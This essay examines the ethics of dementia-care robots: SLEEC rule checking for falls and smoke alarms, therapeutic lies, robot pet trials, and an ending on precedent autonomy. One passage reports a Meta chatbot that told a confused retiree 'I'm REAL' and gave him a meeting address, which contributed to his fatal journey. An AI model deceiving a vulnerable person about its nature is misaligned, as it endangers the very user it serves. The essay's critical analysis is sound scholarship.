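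*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes, but ten minutes later another rule forbids opening them for the next 30. The paper's software looks for such conflicts, so it should also be able to find the one that remains between the smoke and fall rules.

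Even when the rules are consistent, the one-minute bar could make a robot wait for most of a minute while smoke fills a room and a woman lies on the floor. She refused help only with her fall. It would be better to treat a call about smoke and a call about a fall as separate actions, so that refusing one never blocks the other. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot would run, but not in the rules themselves.

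### A person who cannot answer

The fall rule has another fault, which Calinescu and colleagues call over-restrictiveness. A set of rules is over-restrictive if it prevents the robot from doing something it is supposed to do. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help in the four minutes after the fall, when they may need it most.

Time limits can combine to cause the same kind of fault. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of making the call. Each rule seems reasonable, but together they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the designers want it to stay with the person for at least half an hour, it can't do so without breaking a rule.

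To repair ALMI's rule, Calinescu and colleagues add a check for whether the person is responsive. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and look for a reaction. The revised rule is:

- When a person is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent and is responsive, then do not call emergency support within 1 minute.

The revised rule makes the robot call for help when the patient is unconscious. But Calinescu and colleagues' description of how the robot would apply the rule has it block the call unless the patient assents, and does not mention responsiveness. If a programmer followed that description, the robot would again fail to call for help for an unconscious patient.

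The revised rule also has a gap after the minute is over. If a responsive person refuses help, the exception replaces the duty to call, and nothing restores that duty afterwards. A robot could leave her on the floor all night and still comply with the rule. Feng and colleagues' software can find this kind of gap, which they call insufficiency, but only if someone has described the bad outcome. In this case, someone could easily think to add "a person is still on the floor an hour after refusing help".

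### What the checks can prove

The researchers check the rules in two ways. The first compares rules in pairs, looking for conflicts and redundant rules. The second translates the whole set into logic and searches for a sequence of events in which the robot cannot follow every rule. Feng and colleagues applied this second check to nine projects with 233 rules in total, 39 of them from ALMI, and found 62 problems that the teams had missed when they reviewed the rules together and agreed on them.

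People without technical training also have to understand the results. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a test of clearer explanations. To explain a conflict in the ALMI rules, the older version of the software presented 15 facts about the situation, but users needed only three of them. The newer version presented only those three.

Finding no conflicts is strong evidence that the robot can follow all its rules together, but not a guarantee, because Feng and colleagues' search covers only some of the conflicts that arise in particular situations. This result also can't show that the rules are the right ones, since a robot whose only rule was never to call for help would have no conflicts either.

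Another check compares the rules with a model of how the robot behaves. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The user falls while it is fetching ingredients, and by the time it has finished, asked for her assent and called for help, five minutes have passed, one more than the rule allows. The software reports the exact sequence of events, so the engineers can correct the design before anyone is hurt.

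That proof covers the model, and it applies to the real robot only if the robot's sensors and software behave as the model assumes. If the software misclassifies a woman on the floor as a pile of laundry, the fall rule is never triggered, and the robot can leave her there without breaking the rule.

Researchers have done little testing of these abilities on the ALMI robot itself. Feng and colleagues list the project as deployed, but *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes tests in a home-like setting that focused on moving safely around a person and fetching objects. It mentions no test of whether the robot could recognise a fall or understand a refusal. A demonstration video does show the robot helping after a simulated fall.

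The checks also can't supply knowledge that the people writing the rules lack. The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists four people who wrote the project's rules, with expertise in computer science, engineering, moral psychology and law, but no doctor or nurse. The Barcelona centre helped choose what the robot should do, but a clinician working on the rules would probably have asked early on what happens if the patient has hit her head.

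### What a refusal may mean

Under the rule, a patient either assents or doesn't. Suppose three people fall in their kitchens, and each tells the robot, "No, leave me alone." The first is a man with dementia who doesn't recognise the robot and thinks a stranger has broken in. The second is a woman who has hit her head and is confused in a way she wasn't that morning. The third is a woman who slides off her chair every few weeks, is unhurt, and knows how to pull herself up using a stool. She has told her daughter many times that she doesn't want an ambulance for this.

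The revised rule treats all three people alike because each is responsive and has not assented. The robot must not call for help during the first minute, and it has no duty to call after that. This result is good only for the woman who slid off her chair. The woman with the head injury may be in the most danger, and her injury may be why she is refusing.

"Does not assent" also covers people who have not refused anything. A man may be silent because his hearing aid fell out, or he may answer a question the robot didn't ask. "No" is a request for help in reply to "Are you okay?" but a refusal in reply to "Shall I call someone?" A robot that asked both questions and listened only for "no" could mistake one for the other. If it accepted any sound as a response, it would classify a badly injured person who groaned as responsive and unwilling.

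A patient who says "yes" to help may understand the question just as poorly as one who refuses, but acting on a "yes" is usually safer. If a man agrees to a call only out of politeness, the person who answers can talk to him and decide that he needs nothing. An unnecessary trip to hospital would be worse, because it can be very distressing for someone with dementia.

The woman who slides off her chair may have dementia too. As with medication, her diagnosis alone is no reason to ignore her refusal.

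### A better rule for falls

A better rule would distinguish a clear refusal from an unclear answer and from signs of injury. It would also give the robot an option between calling an ambulance and calling nobody, such as contacting a relative or a telecare worker who can speak to the person through the robot. The times below are suggestions, and clinicians and patients would need to set the real ones.

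| Rule | What the robot would need to sense |
|---|---|
| When a person is on the floor, then ask whether they want help within 30 seconds | Whether the person has fallen or is on the floor by choice, including in rooms where the robot is not present |
| When the person accepts help or gives no clear answer, then call emergency support within 1 minute | Quiet or slurred speech; whether the person heard and understood the question |
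| When there is a sign of serious injury, then call emergency support within 1 minute, whatever the person answers | A blow to the head, bleeding, severe pain, trouble breathing, or speech and alertness that are unusual for this person |
| When the person clearly refuses help, then reach someone they know within 2 minutes, otherwise call emergency support, unless a plan made in advance allows waiting, then ask again within 5 minutes | Which question the person is answering; whether the plan covers this kind of fall |
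| When the person has been on the floor for 10 minutes, then reach someone they know within 1 minute, otherwise call emergency support | Whether the person has got up since the fall |

In the SLEEC language, "otherwise" introduces a fallback if the robot misses the deadline. Here it means that the person still gets help if nobody answers the phone.

The patient's answers and the signs of injury are separate triggers because, in Feng and colleagues' version of the logic, the robot checks a rule's conditions at the moment of the trigger. When a woman has just fallen, nobody has asked her anything yet, and signs of a head injury may take several minutes to appear.

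None of these rules forbids a call, so a refusal can't block help in a fire. The robot would generally be barred from making calls about a fall unless one of the rules requires it. This protects the woman who slides off her chair from an ambulance she doesn't want. She would still have to put up with a call to her daughter, at least until they agree on a plan.

A familiar voice is likely to work better than another question from the robot for the man who thinks it is an intruder. His wife might calm him and find out whether he is hurt. She might also realise that he is not making sense and call an ambulance herself. She can do these things even if the robot does not know why he refused help.

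The woman with the head injury depends most on the robot's sensing, and the current hardware provides only part of what she needs. The ALMI robot has speech recognition and a 3D camera on its head that can detect people, according to a project description hosted by the University of Toronto. If she falls in the bathroom while the robot is in the kitchen, the camera won't show whether she hit the sink. The user of the dressing robot wears a smartwatch that detects falls, according to the Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)*. A similar watch would help in rooms outside the camera's view, if she remembers to wear it.

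The robot must also know how the woman usually speaks and how alert she usually is, so that it can notice a change. In *Live Life to Your Fullest*, Yang, Neef and Bruno (2026) propose a robot that regularly assesses an older person's thinking and movement, partly through simple questions from a World Health Organization handbook. Such a robot could compare her answers after a fall with those from the day before. This is still a design concept, and Yang and colleagues warn of "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot interferes because of what it assumes about someone's autonomy and need for care. The robot should therefore treat a change in her answers as a sign of possible injury, and shouldn't conclude from an earlier poor score that she is unable to refuse an ambulance now.

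These rules would still fail in some cases. A woman could refuse help clearly and sound like herself while having a slow bleed that no sensor detects. The call to someone she knows could still get her help, because that person may know she takes blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous. If she takes them, her advance plan should not allow waiting after any fall in which she might have hit her head.

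### Making a robot keep its rules

Checking rules in advance doesn't ensure that the robot follows them once it is running. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built SLEEC@run.time to make a robot follow its rules while it is running. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals. The robot has nine rules, none of which concerns dementia or falls.

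A separate program, the enforcer, runs alongside the robot's own software. It turns data from the robot's sensors into facts such as "the user is not exercising" and checks them against the rules. If a rule applies, the enforcer sends the robot the required action, which overrides the robot's planned action. The researchers can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the software. This would be useful in dementia care, where a rule that suits a patient may no longer suit her a few months later.

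In tests on 750 randomly generated situations, the enforcer chose the expected action every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. That is fast enough, since a frightened person on the floor may need many seconds to answer a question.

The perfect score shows only that the enforcer applied the rules as its designers intended. They gave it the facts about each situation directly, to keep errors in the robot's perception out of the test. They also ran one rule, about exercise, on ARI, a real humanoid robot, which carried out the right actions. The ARI version does not yet enforce time limits, so it couldn't apply ALMI's fall or smoke rules as written.

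De Sanctis and colleagues also interviewed four experts about the nine rules. The experts found them generally clear and correct, and suggested improvements. Under one rule, the robot closes the door for patients who want privacy during exercise. In the version revised after the interviews, the robot asks permission to leave the door open if the room is too warm. But all four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. A nurse or a patient might have questioned the rule that makes the robot encourage a patient who complains of being tired, because for someone with dementia, that complaint may be the only way to say she wants to stop.

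Neither the interviews nor the tests fixed a more serious problem with the mealtime rule. Under this rule, the robot gives a reminder if the patient is not ready to eat. There are three exceptions, for a patient who is asleep, in the dreaming stage of sleep, or at risk of dangerously low blood sugar. In the last case, the robot should alert a nurse.

But the enforcer checks each exception only if all the earlier ones hold, so it would alert the nurse about low blood sugar only if the patient were also asleep and dreaming. If the patient were awake and at risk, the rule would only trigger a reminder to eat, though the robot's general health monitoring might still raise the alarm.

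The 750 tests could not reveal this, because the researchers worked out the expected answers from the same reading of the rules. A nurse who read the rule in plain English would probably assume that low blood sugar always leads to a call for help. Giving each danger its own rule, as in the table for falls, avoids the problem, because a sign of serious injury then leads to a call whatever else is true.

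## When a patient believes something false

A man who mistakes a robot for an intruder may calm down once his wife tells him what it is. Other false beliefs return no matter how often someone corrects them. For example, an 88-year-old woman might ask a robot where her mother is, although her mother died forty years ago, or a man with a robot cat might worry that nobody has fed it. A care robot could tell them both the truth, but the truth might hurt them, and they might soon forget it.

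### What human carers say

In early dementia, carers often use reality orientation. They mention the year, the time of day or the weather, and remind a person of her name, her age and the people close to her. This can help while she can still remember what she hears. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) explain in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that it can distress her in later stages. Carers may then need other approaches.

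The question about the mother shows why. If the woman cannot remember that her mother has died, she hears it as new whenever someone tells her. If she asks four times in an afternoon, a truthful answer may shock her each time. She may also stay sad after she has forgotten the cause, so that a visitor finds her in tears and she cannot say why.

Carers who use validation respond to the feeling behind a patient's words without confirming or correcting the facts. They might tell a patient that she must miss her mother, and ask what the two of them used to cook together. A therapeutic lie goes further, because it is an untruth told to a person with dementia for their benefit. One example is the answer "they'll come tomorrow", which Cox and colleagues take from research on nurses by Cantone and colleagues.

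Such lies are widespread in dementia care, though contested. Øye and Jacobsen identified white lies as one of five kinds of "informal restraint" used by staff in Norwegian nursing homes. The others were distraction, persuasion and pressure, offers, and threats, such as to send a resident back to her room. Cox and colleagues list reasons for therapeutic lies, including getting someone to take medicine, avoiding aggression, relieving stress and spending less time on explanations. Saving time hardly fits the definition of a therapeutic lie, because the benefit goes to the carer.

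### Whether a robot should tell the same lies

Cox and colleagues observe that a robot that fully copied a human carer would sometimes deceive people. They do not say which deceptions are acceptable, and advise only that robots should act in ways that improve people's emotional and physical well-being. But a robot does not have to copy human carers in every respect, and it lacks one of their reasons for lying, lack of time. It can hear the same question for the tenth time without irritation, and stay for half an hour if the patient wants to talk.

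Lying well is also difficult. A therapeutic lie can lose its effect with repetition, so a carer may need new ones. A robot would then need the freedom to make them up, and Cox and colleagues doubt whether people would accept that. A language model can easily invent a story, but judging whom it will comfort is much harder. These models also make other errors when they control a robot.

A lie can cause trouble later even if the patient believes it. If a robot tells a woman that her mother is coming tomorrow, she may put on her coat and wait by the door, or refuse lunch so that they can eat together. When her daughter visits and says that Grandma died years ago, the woman has to decide whether to believe her daughter or the robot.

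In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), the philosopher Andreas Matthias allows deception under four conditions, which Cox and colleagues summarise. The deception must be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent.

A robot that says "let's do our exercises together" could meet all four conditions. The robot isn't really exercising, but the woman can see that, and the invitation may help her stay mobile. "She'll come tomorrow" does much worse. It may calm the woman, which is in her interests, but it leaves her planning her day around a visit that won't happen. Whether it harms her depends on what she does next. Transparency is the hardest condition to meet, because the lie works only if she doesn't see through it. A designer could be open with other people instead, for example by showing the family every answer the robot may give. The woman could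 also choose among the answers while her dementia is still mild, but the lie still wouldn't be transparent to her when she hears it.

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey make a broader case against deception. They argue that deception doesn't require an intention to deceive, and that it matters whether someone ends up with a false belief. They give the example of doll therapy, in which carers offer a person with dementia a doll to hold and talk about. Some people take the doll for a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed so that it can sleep, though the doll's makers probably never intended this.

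The Sharkeys accept that some deceptions do good, but they consider deception wrong when it harms individuals or society, regardless of intent. A patient who thinks a robot cares about her may neglect her friends, or confide things she wouldn't want others to know. Her relatives may visit less because she seems to have company. People may also trust a robot with decisions it cannot make, because it appears to understand them. The Sharkeys would therefore treat such robots somewhat like new drugs, and prohibit their use with vulnerable older people until the makers produced convincing evidence of benefit.

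Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom the Sharkeys criticise, think deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver is manipulating someone for his own ends. A well-meant lie about the mother would pass that test. But a designer with good intentions cannot foresee which patient will put on her coat and go out to meet the bus, so the Sharkeys' test is better for robots. It could still allow some therapeutic lies, but it requires evidence, and Cox and colleagues found little research even on people's attitudes to such lies from robots.

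### Four answers to the question about the mother

The answers below assume that the mother is dead. They are only examples, and the robot would need to adapt the wording to the person.

| Answer | What the robot might say | When it may suit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Your mother died some years ago. Would you like me to ring your daughter?" | Mild dementia, when the person can retain the answer and wants it | She grieves again each time she asks |
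| Response to the feeling | "You're thinking about your mother. Would you like to tell me about her?" | Most cases, as a first answer | She wants a plain answer and feels that the robot is avoiding the question |
| Change of subject | "Shall we look at your photographs?" | After she has had a chance to talk, if she is getting more upset | She still feels frightened or lonely, and now nobody is listening |
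| Lie | "She'll come tomorrow." | Not suitable for a robot to choose by itself | She waits for the visit, or stops trusting the people who contradict it |

The robot needs accurate information about whether the mother is dead before it can choose a good response. A 58-year-old patient with frontotemporal dementia may have a mother who visits every Sunday. If the family's record is out of date, the robot might tell a patient that a living mother is dead, or promise a visit from a mother who died last week.

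The robot also needs to know how the patient has reacted to hearing the truth before. Some people with dementia nod and say they had forgotten, while others cry for an hour. A robot that records these reactions could avoid repeating an answer that upset the patient yesterday. But memory varies from day to day, so the robot shouldn't withhold the truth permanently because of one bad reaction.

The woman may also be asking about her mother because she needs something else. If she asks every evening as it gets dark, she may be frightened. If she asks just before lunch, she may be hungry and remember that her mother used to feed her. Under the need-driven model, the robot would look for such patterns. Turning on a lamp or fetching a carer with a sandwich may then help more than answering the question.

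Responding to the patient's feeling is the best first answer because it is safe even when the robot knows little. "You're thinking about your mother" is true whether the mother is alive or dead. The robot can then say "Tell me about her", because "What is she like?" implies that the mother is alive and "What was she like?" implies that she is dead. The robot shouldn't add that it misses her too. Matthias argues, in a passage the Sharkeys report, that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives because it has no such feeling. Claiming to share the patient's grief would deceive the patient in the same way.

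A critic could say that this answer amounts to a lie, since the robot knows that the mother is dead and keeps quiet. The bioethicists Abram Brummett and Erica Salter hold that an outright lie needs more justification than an omission, but *Justifying Clinical Deception* disputes this. Changing the subject isn't obviously innocent either, since Øye and Jacobsen put distraction in the same category as white lies.

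Withholding the news still has a practical advantage. It gives the woman no appointment to wait for, and the robot can tell her the truth later without contradicting itself. That advantage no longer applies once she asks directly, "Is my mother dead?" She may half remember the funeral, and an evasive answer could frighten her more than a plain one. If she has mild dementia, the robot should tell her gently and stay with her.

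If the truth has severely distressed the patient before, the robot could say that her daughter is the best person to talk to about this, and then call the daughter. The daughter might decide to tell a therapeutic lie, but she can watch her mother's face as she says it and will be there to deal with the consequences. Leaving the choice to her also fits Nordgren's ranking of ways to influence a patient, which places deception just below coercion.

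### Trials of robot seals and cats

A patient can come to believe something false about a robot pet without anyone saying anything untrue. PARO, the best-studied robot pet, looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It has fur, responds to touch and sound, moves its tail and flippers, and makes seal-like sounds.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran what they describe as the largest and most rigorous PARO trial up to that time, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. They randomly assigned whole facilities because residents in the same building would otherwise have come across each other's treatments. In nine facilities, 138 residents got PARO for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, 140 residents got a PARO with its robotic features disabled, which made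 it a plush toy. The other 137 residents, in the remaining nine facilities, received usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal with a set introduction, then left the resident alone with it.

The researchers coded videos from before and during the sessions, and staff filled in an agitation questionnaire. The table gives the main results after ten weeks as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

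| Outcome | PARO compared with plush toy | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not compared |
| Talking to or about the seal | 0.29 | Not compared |
| Showing pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on video | No significant difference | 0.12 |
| Less agitation on the staff questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

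The residents found the working PARO robot more interesting than the toy, but it did not reliably make them happier or calmer than the toy did. Part of its appeal was novelty. In separate week-by-week analyses, PARO's advantage in pleasure over usual care fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.35 in the tenth, and was gone five weeks after the sessions ended. The questionnaire results are less reliable than the video results because many staff left the forms incomplete or blank.

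Residents with PARO also showed more anger than those receiving usual care in weeks 1 and 5. A few people seem to have accounted for much of this. Some were angry because the session interrupted what they were doing, some because other residents kept handling the seal, and some because a research assistant took it away. Losing an animal they believe is alive could be particularly upsetting for residents, but the trial's outcomes don't include whether they thought the seal was real.

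The trial therefore can't show whether the benefit depends on a false belief. Other evidence suggests it doesn't have to. In a study described in Florida Atlantic University's *Cat's Meow*, researchers gave robot cats to people with mild to moderate dementia at an adult day centre and told them that the cats were robots. The participants named their cats, and their mood scores improved over 12 visits. Some may have forgotten or not taken in what the researchers said, but being told didn't stop them from enjoying the cats.

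The review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from a ten-week PARO programme. They are also the most likely to realise that the seal is a machine.

Researchers have since taken robot pets into hospitals. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, randomly assigned patients with dementia, delirium or both to two one-hour sessions with either PARO (45 patients) or a research assistant (42 patients). They report that PARO lowered pain and agitation scores. Comparing the robot with human company is a good test because any visitor may help a lonely patient. Two sessions are too few to show whether the effect lasts after the novelty wears off.

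A trial at Sarasota Memorial Hospital in Florida has attracted more attention. The hospital's *Innovative Trial Using Robotic Pets Enhances Dementia Care, Patient Outcomes at SMH* (2026) announced "meaningful results" in February. Half the patients could choose a robot cat or dog to keep during their stay and take home. According to the Dutch outlet ICT&health, these patients had fewer falls and fewer episodes of dangerously low heart rate and blood pressure. They also had shorter stays, and more of them went straight home instead of to a care facility.

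These effects would be impressive for a toy that costs little more than 100 euros, but ICT&health describes the findings as unpublished, and the announcements give no figures for the differences. BiotechHunter's *Assessing the Effects of Robotic Pets on Patients With Dementia*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 106 participants, so a few patients with unusually long stays could have changed the result. The hospital sponsored the study itself. It also measured many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. ICT&health links low heart rate and blood pressure to stress, although stress usually raises both. Until the full results appear, the trial is only a reason for more research.

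### Whether an enjoyable mistake is a harm

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object to robot pets even if the trials had gone better. He argues that people benefit significantly from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about it, and that this violates a weak duty to see the world accurately. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, reply that people can enjoy treating a machine as if it were alive while knowing that it isn't, much as drivers plead with their cars. Amanda Sharkey watched a man with dementia stroke PARO, talk about pets he had owned, and tell the seal that "whoever made you was very clever".

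Some patients are deceived by robots. Sparrow's argument is weakest when applied to them, because a woman with advanced dementia cannot have a duty to correct a belief that she is no longer able to correct. If anyone has such a duty, it must be the people who give her the robot. Clinicians and researchers disagree about whether they do. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 professionals for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*. One doctor worried about deceiving patients and said that it was all about dignity. Another saw no ethical problem as long as the person felt comfortable, and compared the robot to a child's toy car, although a child usually knows that the car is a toy.

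In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Most supported going along with residents who treated a robot pet as real, for instance by asking whether the kitten was all right in its basket. One thought that believing the cat was real must do a resident good. Another wanted staff to introduce it as a robot, because a resident might become distressed that it never ate or drank. Only seven of the 22 had used a robot pet with residents, so many of these views were predictions.

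The same interviews contain better evidence of harm than any of the philosophical arguments. One resident who couldn't walk safely by herself kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot pet, and she grew irritated when staff stopped her. Another became so possessive that she wouldn't let anyone else hold the robot. A third resident's attachment disrupted her daily routine. The staff treated these as ordinary problems to manage, but a frail woman who walks to the kitchen alone because she believes her robot needs milk could fall and break her hip.

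Believing that a robot pet is a real animal doesn't seem to make people more confused in general. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports on an eight-month University of Plymouth study in eight English care facilities. Residents with robot pets had fewer neuropsychiatric symptoms, including delusions, than those without.

People may object in advance to being misled if they develop dementia. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, asked 825 American adults to imagine having dementia and say how comfortable they would be if their main supporter let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. About 69% said they would be uncomfortable, and only 9% very comfortable. Nearly all the participants were white, and they might mind less about mistaking a robot cat for a real one. Whether preferences like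 these should govern someone's care years later is a separate question.

On balance, a false belief that a person enjoys and cannot correct is not a harm in itself, but it gives carers more to watch for. They don't need to interrupt a woman who is talking to her robot cat. Nor do they need to encourage the mistake, since the benefits in Moyle and colleagues' trial were small, a plush toy provided most of them, and the people in Florida enjoyed their cats after being told they were robots. PARO's European distributors already train buyers to call it a "seal robot" and not to refer to it as a real animal.

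If a care robot sees the woman get up to fetch milk, it can tell her that the cat doesn't need any. This is true, and it may keep her in her chair. If she asks whether the cat is real, the care robot should say that the cat is a robot that purrs when she strokes it.

### Comfort and exploitation

In March 2025, a chatbot's false claim about its identity helped send a man on a journey that ended in his death. The chatbot exchanged text messages with him on Facebook Messenger, and no robot was involved. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcripts. The man, Thongbue Wongbandue, was 76 and lived in New Jersey. He had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017 and had begun to have bouts of confusion. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first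 appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis.

Meta, which owns Facebook, had created the chatbot's persona, "Big sis Billie". It flirted with him, although he never asked for romantic role play. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When the chatbot proposed a visit, he asked repeatedly whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL" and later gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

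His wife and daughter could not talk him out of going, and the police said they couldn't stop him. On the evening of 25 March he hurried off in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives the same outline and classifies the chatbot as having directly contributed to the death. Its summary is AI-generated and adds no independent evidence. The man made this journey only because he believed that a woman was waiting for him, though the chatbot did not physically cause his fall and he could have tripped on any walk. Meta declined to comment on his death.

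"I'm REAL" and "she'll come tomorrow" both answer a confused person's question with what he or she would like to hear. But a carer who lies about a dead mother is trying to spare the patient pain, and her colleagues can know about the lie and stop it if it goes wrong. Wongbandue's family didn't know that the chatbot existed until they looked at his phone the day after he fell. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the company's chatbot rules reflected an emphasis on keeping users engaged. The rules ran to more than 200 pages and did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting meetings.

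This deception was wrong by the Sharkeys' standard because it harmed him, and by Sorell and Draper's if it served the company's interest in his attention. It also met none of Matthias's conditions. The philosopher John Danaher defends some robots that merely appear to have feelings, but his *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes that appearance from deception about the outside world. Deception about an address where nobody is waiting clearly belongs to the second kind.

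Notices that AI generated the messages did not protect Wongbandue. One appeared at the start of the conversation, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the chatbot's name in small type, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. New York now requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, but someone with a failing memory could forget it within minutes. The Sharkeys doubt that even constant reminders would prevent people from becoming attached to a robot, and fear they could spoil the comfort it gives.

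An honest answer when he asked would have had a better chance of keeping him at home. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed if the chatbot had not told him it was real. A care robot should therefore say that it is a machine whenever a patient sincerely asks, even if she has asked before and the answer disappoints her. It should also treat the question as a sign that she may be confused about who is with her. If she is about to act on that confusion, for example by packing a bag or unlocking the front door at night, the robot should call someone she knows.

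## When a patient's present wishes conflict with earlier values

A patient with dementia may want something she would once have refused. An honest answer can correct a false belief, at least for a while, but it can't settle what to do about this kind of conflict. Imagine a woman who gave up meat at 25 because she thought it wrong to kill animals for food, and ate none for the next fifty years. She now has advanced dementia and lives in a care home where a robot brings the meals. At lunch she points at another resident's plate and says "sausage".

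Care homes do get such requests. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* describes lifelong vegetarians and vegans who ask for meat because they have forgotten that they don't eat it. Vegetarian for Life, a British charity for older vegetarians and vegans, describes Oscar, a vegan with Alzheimer's disease. His wife had asked for vegan meals, but staff served him meatballs by mistake and he liked them. A Swedish ethics committee chose to let him have meat.

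### A robot that acts on its user's values

In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn proposes a care robot that would act as a "moral avatar", an extension of its user's moral character. She criticises the Andersons for letting experts decide which duties matter and how to weigh them. Reasonable people disagree about these questions, so she thinks people have a right to make their own moral decisions, especially ones that mainly affect themselves.

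She also criticises robots that pursue only the user's well-being. One design, Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, would monitor signs such as pulse and blood pressure and choose the action likely to benefit the user most. Such a robot would consider the sausage's salt and protein but not the woman's beliefs about animals.

The avatar would start with a fixed set of values from the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. This approach lists what people need to be able to do to flourish, such as keeping healthy, using their minds and forming their own idea of a good life. To make the list more specific, researchers would interview people who need care.

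The robot would then ask its user to choose between options in everyday scenarios. For example, it would ask whether to disturb her if she hasn't moved for a while, and whether to constantly send her medical readings to a hospital. From her answers it would infer a value profile, a ranking of what matters to her, and apply that ranking to new situations. Someone who valued autonomy highly and worried little about her health would get fewer interruptions. The robot would keep refining the profile in daily use, and the user could override its decisions at any time.

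Misselhorn gives no formula, but a simple version could work as follows. Let *w* be how much a point of privacy matters to the user compared with a point of safety. If she accepts a measure that adds 2 points of safety and removes 2 of privacy, *w* is below 1. If she refuses one that adds 2 and removes 4, *w* is above 0.5. The robot can then predict that she will accept any measure that adds at least as much safety as it removes privacy, and refuse any that removes at least twice as much privacy as it adds safety. For measures between these limits, it has to ask her.

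No such number can determine whether the robot should bring the woman the sausage. Even if she ranks autonomy above everything else, the robot could respect her autonomy by bringing the sausage, because she is asking for it, or by withholding it, because she chose earlier in her life not to eat meat.

Misselhorn concludes that an avatar could strengthen autonomy, perhaps better than relatives or human carers, who may impose their own moral views. The avatar would act on the user's values when she cannot, for example by reminding her to take medicine she is about to forget. Training it would make her think about what matters to her, and she would stay in charge because she could override it.

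This argument is reasonable for the people Misselhorn has in mind, who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. She excludes people with dementia, but a user could train an avatar at 75 and develop dementia at 80, with the robot still in her home. If the user then asks for meat, her override contradicts her profile, and the robot needs a way to decide which to follow.

### Dworkin on earlier choices

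The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for respecting a patient's earlier values. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that people's autonomy matters, even when their choices are bad for them, because it lets them shape a whole life according to their own values. He finds it inadequate to justify autonomy on the grounds that people usually know their own interests best, because autonomy also protects the smoker who admits that smoking is bad for him and the patient who gives up treatment so that someone else can have it.

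On Dworkin's view, a woman with mild dementia keeps her right to autonomy if her choices are fairly stable and fit the life she has led. If her choices constantly contradict each other, she has lost the ability that this right protects, but she still has a right to decisions in her best interests. Dworkin would judge this ability in general, whereas the test in English law applies to one decision at a time.

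Dworkin then argues that choices made before dementia keep their authority, a principle he calls precedent autonomy. His example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is of sound mind, doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his decision. But if he begs only because an accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks the transfusion would violate his autonomy, because he has lost the capacity to cancel his earlier decision.

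Dworkin accepts that this reasoning has harsh results. If a person with dementia pleads for life-saving treatment that she refused in an earlier document, respecting her autonomy would still require doctors to withhold it. He allows that people may be unable to deny her the treatment, but says that giving it would go against her autonomy.

If the vegetarian wrote at 70 that she wanted no meat even if dementia made her ask for it, precedent autonomy supports a vegetarian lunch. It doesn't apply if she wrote nothing, because Dworkin requires an actual decision about the patient's present circumstances, not just consistency with her former habits. This is a serious problem for the avatar, because it works by inference. Her answers about privacy and hospital reports, and even fifty years of vegetarian shopping, are only evidence of what she would have decided.

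Dworkin's later book *Life's Dominion* offers another kind of support for her old beliefs. Davies explains in *Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia* that Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a piece of cake, from critical interests, which give a life its shape. Dworkin thinks critical interests should take priority when the two conflict, so the woman's vegetarianism could count as part of her good even without a document.

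### Dresser on present interests

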